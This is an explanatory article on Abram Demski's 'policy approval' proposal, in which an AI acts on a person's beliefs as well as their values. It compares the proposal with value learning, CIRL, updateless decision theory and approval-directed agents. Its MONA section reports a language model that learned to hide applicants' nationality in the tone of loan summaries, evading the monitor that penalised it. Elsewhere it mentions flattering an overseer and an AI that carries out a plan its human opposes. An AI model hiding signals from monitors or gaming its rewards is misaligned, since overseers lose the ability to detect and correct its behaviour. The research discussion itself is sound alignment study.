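# Policy approval: Abram Demski's proposal that an AI act on human beliefs as well as human values

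## What problem was policy approval meant to solve?

Policy approval is Abram Demski's 2018 proposal that an AI acting on a person's behalf should take whichever action that person would expect to turn out best, given their own beliefs as well as their own values.

Policy approval came out of an argument between Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Demski had told Armstrong that an AI that learned your utility function and tried to maximize it would still not be perfectly aligned with you, and Armstrong asked for specific examples. *Policy Alignment*, which Demski posted in reply on 30 June 2018, gives the examples and what Demski calls a "very sketchy alternative" that came from a conversation with another researcher, Andrew Critch.

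The post was first titled "Policy Approval", and Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, listed it under that title two days later. Demski already disliked the name because it sounded too much like the "approval-directed agent" of Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, a different design in which the agent picks each action by the rating it expects its overseer to give. In the comments, Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, suggested "policy alignment", and Demski edited the post to use that name. Both names refer to the same rule. In May 2019 Demski included the post in a five-post sequence, *Alternate Alignment Ideas*, and described all five as brainstorming about what it means for a system to be helpful to a human.

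### Beliefs, values and value learning

In decision theory, an agent's probability function assigns each way the world might be a number between 0 and 1, and its utility function assigns each of those worlds a number for how good it would be. The expected utility of an action is the average of these utilities, weighted by how probable each world is if the agent takes that action.

Suppose a gardener thinks there is a 20% chance of frost tonight and would lose 10 units of utility if frost killed the seedlings. Leaving them uncovered has an expected loss of 2 units, and covering them takes effort worth 1 unit, so the gardener covers them. If the gardener put the chance of frost at 5%, the expected loss would be only half a unit, and the gardener would leave them uncovered. The gardener's different beliefs lead to different actions even though the values are the same in both cases.

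A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before taking in some body of evidence, such as tonight's forecast. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent may be in. For example, a policy could be to cover the seedlings if the forecast is below two degrees and otherwise leave them uncovered.

Value learning is the plan of having an AI infer what people value and then pursue it, so that nobody has to write human values down as code. Much of the technical work builds on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which uses an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, a step-by-step score that the behaviour is presumably meant to maximize. IRL assumes that behaviour reveals values. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), AI researchers have largely adopted this premise without considering alternatives, including when they train language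 models on people's preferences.

Demski had in mind the version of value learning in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). They saw two flaws in applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to a person. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone making morning coffee would try to get coffee for itself. IRL also assumes that the person is just doing the task, but making coffee efficiently is a bad way to teach anyone to make it.

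So they modeled the problem as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines what it is. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. The human teaches and the robot learns without being instructed to, because doing so increases their shared reward.

In the paper's office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that began with every θ equally likely, and expected the human to act as if alone, would take two staples to mean a real preference and make 90 more. Those would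 be worth 45.9 to the human, while 50 of each would be worth 50. If the robot instead takes one of each to mean near-indifference and responds with 50 of each, the human can give up 0.02 to gain about 4.

Demski's complaint depends on the human and the robot having different beliefs, but in CIRL as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, their beliefs differ only about θ. Both players know the single prior that covers the starting state and θ, and a single rule governs how actions change the world. The only private information is θ, which the human holds. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the human a "full information agent" and use this fact to solve larger versions of the game. A CIRL robot therefore never knows something about the world that its human doesn't. Demski is objecting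 to an AI that an engineer might naturally build on this model, one that learns the reward from a person and then maximizes it using its own, different picture of the world. From here on, "value-learning agent" means an AI of this kind.

### People make mistakes

Before such an agent can pursue a person's values, it has to find out what they are, which is the problem Armstrong's own work addresses. People are not perfectly rational, and an AI that assumes they are will treat every mistake as a preference. So it has to infer both what the person wants and how well they pursue it.

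In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner" that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. They proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both p and R. Their proof assumes the AI already knows the person's full policy, meaning what the person would do in every state, so more observation can't help.

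Even so, any reward function fits the policy, given a suitable planner. The most alarming example uses a planner −p that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p given −R does exactly what p does given R. A competent person who wants R therefore behaves identically to a perfectly anti-competent person who wants the opposite of R and botches every attempt to get it.

A preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second story, absurd as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The anti-rational pair adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Other silly pairs are probably simpler than the true one. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to follow this policy. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever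 they in fact do in each situation. Any correct pair has to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself, and these two add almost nothing to it. A realistic account has to add a great deal, such as exactly how far irrelevant numbers sway what someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

That last step is a conjecture backed by qualitative argument, and all the simplicity results assume a "reasonable" programming language. The sign flip is solid, though, and it is serious even without that step, because an AI that gets the sign wrong works against the person with full competence.

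It is still possible to infer what people want, since people do it with each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. An AI would need some of these assumptions too. Demski understood Armstrong to be optimistic that we know enough of them for the inference to work.

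Work from 2025 and 2026 has made little difference to this problem. Much of it concerns a milder ambiguity, which remains even when the observer knows how the person plans. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour then fixes the reward only up to a "potential". This means that adding a bonus for being in each state and subtracting the discounted bonus expected from the next state leaves the policy unchanged. Researchers can get round this by watching the person in varied environments or by settling for less than the exact reward, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) combines the two. Varied environments do not help with the sign flip, because the flipped pair predicts the same behaviour in all of them.

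*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that an AI can infer some human values from others because they are related as means and ends. For example, someone who gets a flu shot values being vaccinated, and so presumably values not having the flu. This seems right, but it assumes that people choose sensible means to their ends, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary.

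### Even a perfectly rational person is ambiguous

Demski points out that even if all that were solved and the person made no mistakes, a second ambiguity would remain between what the person believes and what the person values.

Take any proposition A, such as "I cover the seedlings". Write P(A) for its probability and V(A) for the expected utility given that A is true. The agent prefers A to B when V(A) is greater than V(B). Now define

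Q(A) = P(A)V(A).

Q adds up the way probability does: if A and B can't both be true, the Q of "A or B" is Q(A) + Q(B). Preference depends only on the ratio of Q to P. So mix the two, using four constants:

P′ = cQ + dP
Q′ = aQ + bP

Choose the constants so that ad − bc is positive, P′ is positive wherever P is, and P′ gives probability 1 to the whole space of possibilities. P′ then obeys all the laws of probability. Dividing Q′ by P′ gives the new expected utilities:

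V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d).

This rises whenever V rises. For any two propositions,

V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc)(V(A) − V(B)) / [(cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d)].

Both factors in the denominator are positive because P′ is positive, so the two differences have the same sign and every preference is preserved. Learning doesn't change this, since an agent that learns E compares "A and E" with "B and E", which are propositions like any others.

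If c is zero, the transformation only rescales utilities, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Otherwise, it also changes the probabilities. This is possible only if the agent's utilities have a ceiling or a floor, because if some prospects were arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, P′ would be negative somewhere. Demski calls the change a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who found it long before Vladimir Nesov explored the same idea. People at MIRI call a probability function and a utility function combined a "probutility", as a reminder that choices reveal only the combination.

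Switching to Leonard Savage's well-known theory of rational choice does not seem to avoid the problem. His theory gives each agent a unique probability function, but according to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, it does so only by assuming that an outcome is worth the same whatever state the world is in, which no choice could ever test. Without that assumption, one can multiply the probability of a state by some factor and divide the utilities in that state by the same factor without changing their products. The gardener who sees a 20% chance of losing 10 might equally see a 5% chance of losing 40.

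Researchers who want to measure beliefs usually separate beliefs from rewards by assuming what the reward is. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a game, who can be assumed to get a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With the reward fixed, researchers can infer something about the player's beliefs from their behaviour. A value-learning agent can't do this, because it is trying to learn the reward.

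Demski gives the example of an agent who cares only about worlds where love is real. It assigns utility zero to every world without love, so nothing that happens in those worlds matters to it. Such an agent will seem to ignore evidence that love isn't real. It would make the same choices whether it believes the evidence and doesn't care what happens if love is an illusion, or it started out nearly certain that love is real.

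The formula turns one reading into the other. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that love is real, and values the worlds with love at 1 on average and never below 0. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 1.96 and d = 0.02, the formula lowers the probability that love isn't real from 50% to 1% without changing any of the agent's preferences.

This matters only because a value-learning AI takes the agent's utility function without the matching probabilities and supplies its own. Suppose the AI must choose between a guaranteed world that the agent in the example values at 0.4 and a gamble that, by the AI's own estimate, is equally likely to produce a world worth 1 or a loveless one. The gamble is better under the original utilities, 0.5 against 0.4, but the guaranteed world is better under the rotated utilities, about 0.50 against 0.25. The AI could not learn which set to use from anything the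 agent did or would do.

Policy approval avoids this second ambiguity by never separating beliefs from values. It doesn't avoid the first, and Demski sets human irrationality aside in the main argument. It makes sense for an AI to work out which of our actions are mistakes and disregard them, since nobody wants an assistant that reproduces their blunders. It is much less obvious that an AI should separate a person's beliefs from their values only to discard the beliefs.

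## How does the rule choose an action, and how does it differ from other designs?

Demski states the rule for a robot that is helping a perfectly rational human:

R(e) = argmax over a_i of Σ_s P_H(s | R(e) = a_i) U_H(s)

Here e is the robot's epistemic state, everything it has observed and knows, and R(e) is the action it takes in that state. The a_i are the actions it could take, and each s is a complete way the world might be. P_H(s | R(e) = a_i) is the probability the human gives to world s, supposing the robot takes action a_i in state e. U_H(s) is how good that world would be by the human's utility function. The sum is the action's expected utility according to the human's beliefs and values, and "argmax" picks the action with the highest expected utility.

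The value-learning agent follows the same formula with one letter changed:

R(e) = argmax over a_i of Σ_s P_R(s | R(e) = a_i) U_H(s)

P_R is the robot's own probability function. Demski assumes this agent knows U_H exactly from the start, so none of its errors can come from a mistake about values.

The first formula uses the human's prior probabilities, which are not conditioned on e, so the human doesn't have to see what the robot sees. The choice depends on what the human would think in advance about what the robot should do if it ever finds itself in state e.

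This doesn't stop the robot from using its evidence. The gardener puts the chance of frost at 5%. Losing the seedlings would cost 10 units and covering them costs 1, so the gardener leaves them uncovered. Suppose the robot has a frost sensor, and the gardener thinks it gives a warning on 90% of frosty nights and 10% of other nights. Covering the seedlings after a warning has an expected cost of 0.14, because warnings come on 14% of nights. Leaving them uncovered on those nights has an expected cost of 0.45. So the gardener wants the robot to cover the seedlings when it gets a warning, and the robot does so even if the gardener is asleep.

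But suppose the gardener thinks the sensor goes off on half of all nights, whether or not there is frost. Then the expected loss is 0.5 for covering the seedlings after a warning and 0.25 for ignoring it. A policy-approval robot leaves the seedlings uncovered, because it gives evidence only as much weight as the human thinks it should. A value-learning robot that trusts the sensor covers them.

### The analogy with updateless decision theory

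In the gardener's case, the robot would do the same thing even if the formula conditioned on e. Nights without a warning add the same amount to both options, so they cancel out. Not conditioning on e matters only when the robot's behaviour in e affects worlds where e never happens, for instance because somebody has predicted that behaviour. Demski modeled his rule on updateless decision theory (UDT), which deals with cases like this.

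UDT is meant to prevent dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent would commit in advance to one choice but make a different one when the time comes. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose a theft would lower her utility by 2 and taking revenge would lower it by another 10. If Bob knows she would take revenge, he steals with probability 1%, and otherwise with probability 90%. Beforehand, being vengeful has an expected loss of 0.12, compared with 1.8 for being forgiving. Once Bob has stolen something, though, an agent that chooses the best action given what it now knows will let him go, because revenge would only add to the loss. Bob can foresee that, so he will probably steal. A UDT agent does whatever looks best from its prior, so it would take revenge, and Bob rarely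 steals from it because he expects this.

Policy approval puts the human in the place of the earlier self and the AI in the place of the later one. In both cases the later party knows more and may want to depart from what the earlier party would have chosen, but the earlier party's view prevails. The analogy is imperfect because Alice ordinarily has good reason to trust her later self, which has her old beliefs plus some news. A human lacks that reason if the AI started from quite different beliefs.

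Wei Dai first described UDT in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and a commenter there proposed a rule very close to Demski's. The commenter suggested that an AI should do what its creator would want it to do. The creator imagines having enough time and computing power to write a table with the best output for every possible input, and the AI looks up its answer. "Best" means best by the creator's expectations when writing the code. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. Its purpose was to get an AI through decision puzzles without special exceptions.

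In one respect the table is better than Demski's formula, because the creator fills it in as a whole, while the formula picks one action at a time. UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ in the same way, and Demski says he will mostly ignore the difference. UDT 1.0 picks the best action for the input it has received, while UDT 1.1 first finds the best complete policy and then follows it. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) writes UDT 1.1 as a calculation whose first step depends on no input. That step computes the expected utility of every mapping f from inputs to outputs and calls the best one f\*. On receiving input X, the agent returns f\*(X).

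An agent that chooses single actions can earn less than one that chooses a whole policy. Suppose someone flips a coin, shows it to an agent, and offers it $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. UDT 1.1 always takes the $20, but UDT 1.0 may take the $10 if its prior makes it expect its counterpart to do the same. A policy-approval robot would have the same problem. If the human is 90% sure that the robot would take $10 on the other side of the coin, whatever it does on this side, then taking $10 has an expected value of $9 and taking $20 has an expected value of $2. The robot therefore takes $10 on both sides, although the human would much prefer the policy of always taking $20. Using the human's expectations to rank whole policies instead of single actions would fix this, and the rest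 of the proposal allows it.

### Why the robot needn't separate beliefs from values

A rotation changes a person's probabilities and utilities together and leaves their preferences alone. Suppose a robot has to decide whether to open a shop on Sunday (A) or keep it closed (B), and G is the proposition that tourists come. The owner thinks all four combinations are equally likely. Here are the owner's probabilities and utilities before and after the rotation P′ = P + Q/4, Q′ = Q, where Q is probability times utility:

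| World | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, tourists | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 4/3 |
| Open, no tourists | 0.25 | −1 | 0.1875 | −4/3 |
| Closed, tourists | 0.25 | −1 | 0.1875 | −4/3 |
| Closed, no tourists | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The owner prefers opening to staying closed on both readings. On the first reading, opening has an expected utility of 0.5 and staying closed has −0.5. On the second, the expected utilities are 0.44 and −0.57.

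A value-learning robot facing the same decision might think tourists have a 40% chance of coming if the shop opens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. With the first set of utilities, its expected utility is 0.2 for opening and −0.1 for staying closed, so it opens the shop. With the second set, the figures are −0.27 and −0.13, so it keeps the shop closed. A policy-approval robot opens the shop in both cases because it combines each set of utilities with that set's own probabilities.

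The rule chooses the same action under every rotation. It chooses the action with the highest conditional expected utility V, and a rotation replaces V with a number that rises whenever V rises, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

On the first reading, the owner thinks tourists are equally likely whether or not the shop opens, but on the second, the chance of tourists is 67% if it opens and 43% if it doesn't. Oddly, this makes the decision to open evidence that tourists will come. Demski's *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* describes a similar case in which a traveller chooses between two paths without knowing which of two worlds they are in. After a rotation, going left becomes evidence for the world where going right is better. Demski had thought he roughly understood what rotations do until he worked out this example.

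This matters because Demski also allows a causal version of the rule, for humans who think that way. A causal reasoner considers what an action would cause and ignores what it is only evidence for. If opening the shop has no effect on whether tourists come, the owner should use the same probability of tourists for both actions. The proof above doesn't cover the causal version, where the result can fail.

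For example, suppose opening is worth 4 with tourists and −3 without, and nothing else changes. On the first reading, the causal calculation still gives 0.5 for opening and −0.5 for staying closed. After the same rotation, opening is worth 2 with tourists and −12 without, and the overall probability of tourists is about 0.69. Using that probability for both actions gives −2.4 for opening and −0.9 for staying closed, so the causal calculation now favors staying closed. The conditional calculation still gives 0.44 for opening and −0.57 for staying closed.

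A comment on *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* suggests a way to get the result back, which is to start from the probabilities that would hold if the agent were made to take each action and apply the transformation to those. In the shop example, this restores 0.44 and −0.57, but the rotated owner now believes that opening the shop brings tourists to town, with an 89% chance of them coming if it opens and a 43% chance if it doesn't. So the causal rule gives the same result after rotation only if the rotation is allowed to change the human's beliefs about what causes what. If the robot somehow knew that the owner thinks the shop has no influence on whether tourists come, it could rule out this reading, and beliefs and values would be less entangled than Demski's argument suggests.

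### Imitation learning

Imitation learning, in which the AI copies what people do, might seem a simpler way to avoid separating beliefs from values. The AI has to learn only the human's policy, which already reflects the human's beliefs and mistakes. In the comments on Demski's post, Rohin Shah suggested that preferring policy approval to value learning was like preferring imitation learning to inverse reinforcement learning. Demski thought the analogy was fairly good but not perfect.

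A policy-approval robot does what the human would want the robot to do, whereas an imitator does what the human would do in its place. For example, a robot imitating someone who makes morning coffee would end up drinking the coffee itself. The two designs also differ when the robot is better than the human at something. Demski's example is a manager who can write down the scheduling problems that come up at work but can't solve them, and who trusts the AI's planning program to solve them without causing other trouble. A policy-approval AI would run the program and tell the manager the answers. If the manager distrusted the program, the AI wouldn't use it. Shah still worried that a rule like this would limit the AI to roughly human ability.

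### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent also relies on a human's judgement to choose its actions. The agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, Hugh understands the current situation and has a few hours to rate the action from 0 to 1.

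Demski granted that his rule somewhat resembled this, but not enough to justify using the word "approval" for both. He didn't list the differences, but a few are easy to see. Arthur has to learn how Hugh rates actions, while Demski's robot has to learn the human's probutilities. Hugh also rates an action after learning about the situation and thinking it over, so his rating reflects his improved beliefs, whereas Demski's human judges from the prior. Christiano also wants the overseer to get wiser over time, with more capable overseers taking over as the agents improve.

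Hugh's ratings work as expected utilities only if he makes them reflect how much worse one outcome is than another. In Christiano's example, Arthur is considering driving across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. But if Hugh rates a slightly longer safe route at 0.995 when the bridge is sound, Arthur takes that route, because crossing has an expected rating of only 0.99. In Demski's formula, U_H accounts for how much worse one outcome is than another automatically.

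*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), whose senior author is Shah, turns a goal much like Christiano's into a training method called "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to take actions that lead to high rewards later, including through tricks its designers didn't want and may not notice. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with what comes next. An early step that sets up a later trick earns no extra credit for doing so unless the overseer thinks the step is a good idea.

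In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers created data in which nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model didn't hide nationality in its summaries, and its decisions were about as good as possible without knowing nationality.

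Farquhar and colleagues then tried basing approval on results instead of predictions. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and scored the summary by how well the decision turned out. The hidden signals came back, so the protection only works if approval depends on what the overseer *expects*, even when better information is available. Demski gives up better information in much the same way by using P_H instead of P_R. I think this result is the best experimental support for that choice, though it comes from short tasks and a toy grid world.

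Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could get predictions from a research team or a prediction market, which would let the AI learn plans the overseer couldn't have judged alone. But traders in a market might spot the hidden nationality signal, correctly forecast a high reward, and so lead the overseer to unknowingly approve a trick. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering the overseer. And it rules out brilliant moves that look like mistakes to people, so Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

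### Using beliefs to recover values

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling human beliefs so that an AI can correct for them rather than act on them. They start with an older experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated how well it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but got a good rating because it looked like it was grasping it. An AI that assumes such ratings are accurate learns to put its hand in front of balls. If it knew what the evaluators believed they were seeing, it could work out that they like grasping.

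Lang and Forré describe what happens as a list of features, each present to some degree, and assume that a person's rating is the sum of the features they *believe* are present, weighted by how much they value each one. If the AI knows the beliefs and the ratings, it can solve for the values. Say an evaluator cares about whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it bumps the table. Their rating of a video in which they believe they see only a grasp gives the value of grasping. Subtracting that from their rating of a video in which they believe they see both gives the value of bumping. If they always believe the two happen together, the ratings give only the sum of the two values. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough, across everything they observe, to cover all the combinations of features that can actually occur.

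This is value learning with a better way of interpreting feedback. The AI learns people's beliefs to correct for them, then pursues their values according to what really happens. That is clearly right for the robot hand, since nobody wants a robot to act on their mistaken belief about a video. But the method needs to know the beliefs before it can find the values, and rotation shows that choices alone can't reveal them. Lang and Forré accept that no one can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They suggest building a looser model from the internal features of large AI models, but they haven't tried this yet.

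### A robot that waits for consent

Demski later sketched another alternative to value learning, in which human beliefs limit what the robot does. The idea came from a conversation about an imaginary golem that suffers every moment of its life but says it wants to keep living. Demski then imagined a more confused golem, which would prefer to die but believes it loves life. Someone who cares only about this golem's welfare might kill it, while someone who respects its autonomy would talk to it and let it decide.

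A robot built on the second attitude acts only with your informed consent. It does nothing until it is confident that you want something done and understand what will follow. It doesn't ask about every detail. If it knows you take cream in your coffee, it can infer that you consent to cream. You also don't have to foresee everything. A trip to buy bananas will slightly change the weather, and eventually which cities get hurricanes, but you can still consent to the trip. But if the robot chose its route so that the hurricanes would cause an economic collapse, it would need to ask you about that separately.

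A consent-based robot has to learn what people believe, to know whether they are informed, and what they want, to know whether they consent. Demski admits that this brings back essentially all the difficulties of value learning, and perhaps more. The robot also uses beliefs differently: a policy-approval agent may carry out a plan its human has never heard of if the human's prior favours it, but a consent-based robot may not, however good the plan looks to either of them.

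Wei Dai objected that people value autonomy, so an AI that learned their values properly would respect it, and he asked why it should be imposed on anyone who doesn't value it. Demski replied that one could say the same about corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. He argued that both are worth building in because the value learning might go wrong. Dai responded that people probably want autonomy for its own sake but want corrigible AI only because it is useful. He accepted, though, that autonomy could also serve as a safeguard.

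Shah liked the idea for practical reasons, since informed consent is probably easier to define than the whole of human values, and an AI that got it roughly right would probably behave well. But he thought it was more like a restriction on the AI than part of the AI's goal, and he saw that as a disadvantage. A somewhat corrigible AI would want to become more corrigible because its human would prefer that, while an AI that is somewhat good at respecting consent has no similar reason to get better at it.

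## Can an AI that knows our values exactly still act against our wishes?

Demski thinks it can. He gave three cases in *Policy Alignment* and a fourth in the comments. In all of them, the AI knows the human's utility function exactly and maximizes it according to its own beliefs. He made the AI updateless because an ordinary agent would fail in some of these cases anyway. He wanted to show that the AI's beliefs could be at fault even when its decision theory wasn't.

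### A digit of pi

The game comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega now tells you that the coin landed tails. Paying gets you nothing, and Nesov stipulates that you will never meet Omega again. Before the toss, though, being someone who pays was worth

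0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and being someone who refuses was worth nothing. UDT therefore pays.

Nesov's readers disagreed about whether to pay. One asked the others to imagine that the coin had landed the other way and Omega told them they would have won $10,000 if they were the kind of person who pays. They would then wish they were that kind of person, the reader argued, and the only way to be one is to pay when asked. Another replied that the coin had already landed, so handing over $100 couldn't improve anyone's chances of anything.

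Demski replaces the coin with a digit of pi. His AI starts with a database of theorems that includes the first million digits, so its prior contains them all. The human knows a hundred digits at most. Suppose Omega asks for money if some distant digit is odd and pays out if it is even, and the digit is odd. The human thinks odd and even are equally likely, so they value a policy of paying at $4,950. The AI has known the digit from the start, so even judged by its prior, paying is worth −$100, and it refuses. If Omega approaches the human instead, the AI may try to stop the human from paying, as far as it can without going against the human's other values.

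Shah replied that he would want this. If the AI knows he is about to lose money, it should prevent the loss. He also found it strange that someone who knew the digit wouldn't pay, while someone who knew only that the AI knew the digit would want the AI not to intervene.

If the AI blocks the payment whenever it sees that the digit is the losing one, Omega will predict this and pay nothing when the digit is the winning one. By the human's odds, this policy reduces the value of the deal from $4,950 to zero. The deal has no such value to someone who already knows that the digit is odd.

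But this argument will only persuade people who think one should pay Omega, and Demski accepted that it "won't land" with anyone else. The case also requires Omega to be uncertain about the digit when it offers the deal, because if everyone but the human knows the answer, Omega is just asking for $100.

### Half the money in a box

Demski then described to Shah a game in which nobody has to pay anything. The AI can take all of the money in a box or half of it. Omega puts $1,000 in the box if it predicts that the AI will take half, and $10 otherwise. An AI that takes half therefore gets $500, and an AI that takes everything gets $10.

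Omega predicts the AI's choice with a short, quick program that relies on a stronger logic than the AI's, and the AI's database happens to contain a proof of what this program does. So the AI knows from the start how much money is in the box. Taking all of a known amount yields more than taking half, so the value-learning AI takes everything and gets $10. A human who trusts Omega's predictions but hasn't seen the proof would want it to take half. Demski wrote that a policy-approval agent might well take *all* the money. This must be a slip, because the example supports his argument only if that agent takes half. Shah asked him whether he meant half.

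A commenter also objected that the AI has nothing left to decide, because Omega's choice depends on the AI's policy, so a proof of what Omega does is also a proof of what the AI does. Demski answered that the AI might not recognize it as a proof about its own action, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. The AI could then know Omega's prediction without knowing its own action. Once it is certain how much is in the box, it can't treat its choice as having any bearing on the amount, so it takes everything.

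The same objector said that without the proof in its prior, a value-learning AI with a good decision theory would get the $500. Demski agreed, as long as the AI still knew enough to understand the game. This is a large concession, since the AI loses money because its prior contains too much, and giving it the human's prior is only one way to fix that.

### An AI with too little in its prior

Another way is to give the AI a prior with no particular information about Earth. The Solomonoff prior, for example, covers every world that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. An ordinary agent could start with this prior and learn where it is, but an updateless agent keeps making decisions based on the whole prior, including all the strange worlds in it.

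Suppose the prior gives a 2% probability to a world run by powerful aliens and 1% to ours. The aliens offer to create 100 units of what humans value in their world if the AI sacrifices 100 units in ours to promote alien values. Under the prior, the deal has an expected gain of 2 and an expected loss of 1, so the AI accepts it, however much evidence it has that it is on Earth. Demski didn't think this bargain was very likely, but he found it quite plausible that some weird universe is more probable than ours under the Solomonoff prior and that someone there would make an offer of this kind. A policy-approval AI would accept only if humans approved of the deal.

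This case arises only if the AI cares about what happens in worlds it has good evidence it isn't in, and if its designer has combined a very broad prior with complete updatelessness. That combination looks like a mistake whatever one thinks of value learning.

But it is hard to avoid both mistakes at once. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an agent that initially sees a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega's request. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent refuses Omega on Earth as well. In another example, Omega asks for another $100 every week because of the same coin toss. A UDT agent keeps paying forever, for the benefit of a world in which the coin landed the other way. Agents need broad priors to learn what kind of world they live in, but an updateless agent with a broad prior may never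 act on what it learns.

In 2018, Demski hoped that the human prior would fall between these extremes. People don't know a million digits of pi, and they don't take Lizard World very seriously. Nobody had a good account of how to be updateless about mathematics, and an AI that used the human prior might not need one.

Demski has since raised doubts about this. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, he called "which prior?" a basic problem with UDT. He also asked whether realistic agents have a prior at all, or only a series of partly coherent beliefs. If they don't have one, there may be no human prior for the AI to use. He added that it was reasonable to think updatelessness was "doomed", and that he had sometimes thought so himself.

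The 2024 essay also considers a case in which we know the correct human utility function, have a working version of UDT, and only need to give it a prior. The obvious choice seems to be our own prior, which we don't know exactly. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI could find out which is right although we can't. If it acts updatelessly on an even mixture of the two, it may do something catastrophic according to our actual prior. So the AI should at least update on which prior is correct. Demski thinks people are in much the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

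*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers when an updateless agent should use evidence. In its example, Omega tosses a coin with an unknown bias after you have seen some practice tosses. If the coin lands on the losing side, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands on the other side, you win $100 if Omega predicts that you would have paid. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those particular practice tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and refuse to pay if the losing side's probability is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay.

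This gives a sensible rule for coins, which is to use the evidence if Omega's prediction takes it as given. Demski and colleagues would like a similar rule for things an agent learns by calculation, which would include digits of pi, but they say it isn't yet clear how to get one. Until someone finds one, it is hard to say what an AI that knows the digit ought to do.

### A plan the human thinks will fail

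Demski's remaining case doesn't need Omega, aliens or updatelessness. An AI has a plan that will gain 10 units of human utility if it works and lose 100 if it fails. The AI thinks it has a 95% chance of working, and the human thinks it has a 40% chance:

AI: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5
Human: 0.40 × 10 − 0.60 × 100 = −56

There is no time to test who is right. A value-learning AI carries out the plan, and a policy-approval AI doesn't. The human doesn't have to be especially pessimistic to object, since anyone who gives the plan less than about a 91% chance of working would want the AI to leave it alone.

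The two designs differ here only if the human and the AI have different priors. It isn't enough for the AI to have seen more. Suppose the AI has evidence that both it and the human consider twice as likely if the plan works as if it doesn't. This evidence would raise the probability that the plan works from 25% to 40% for the human, and from about 90% to 95% for the AI. Policy approval uses the evidence but starts from the human's 25%. If the human had also started at 90%, both designs would go ahead with the plan.

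Demski admitted that one might ask how the AI and the humans came to disagree so badly with no time to sort it out. A value-learning AI might have set up safeguards against this beforehand, because people want to be involved in big decisions about their future. But the problem can arise even without time pressure, because some plans can't be tested without carrying them out, and more time wouldn't settle a disagreement about those.

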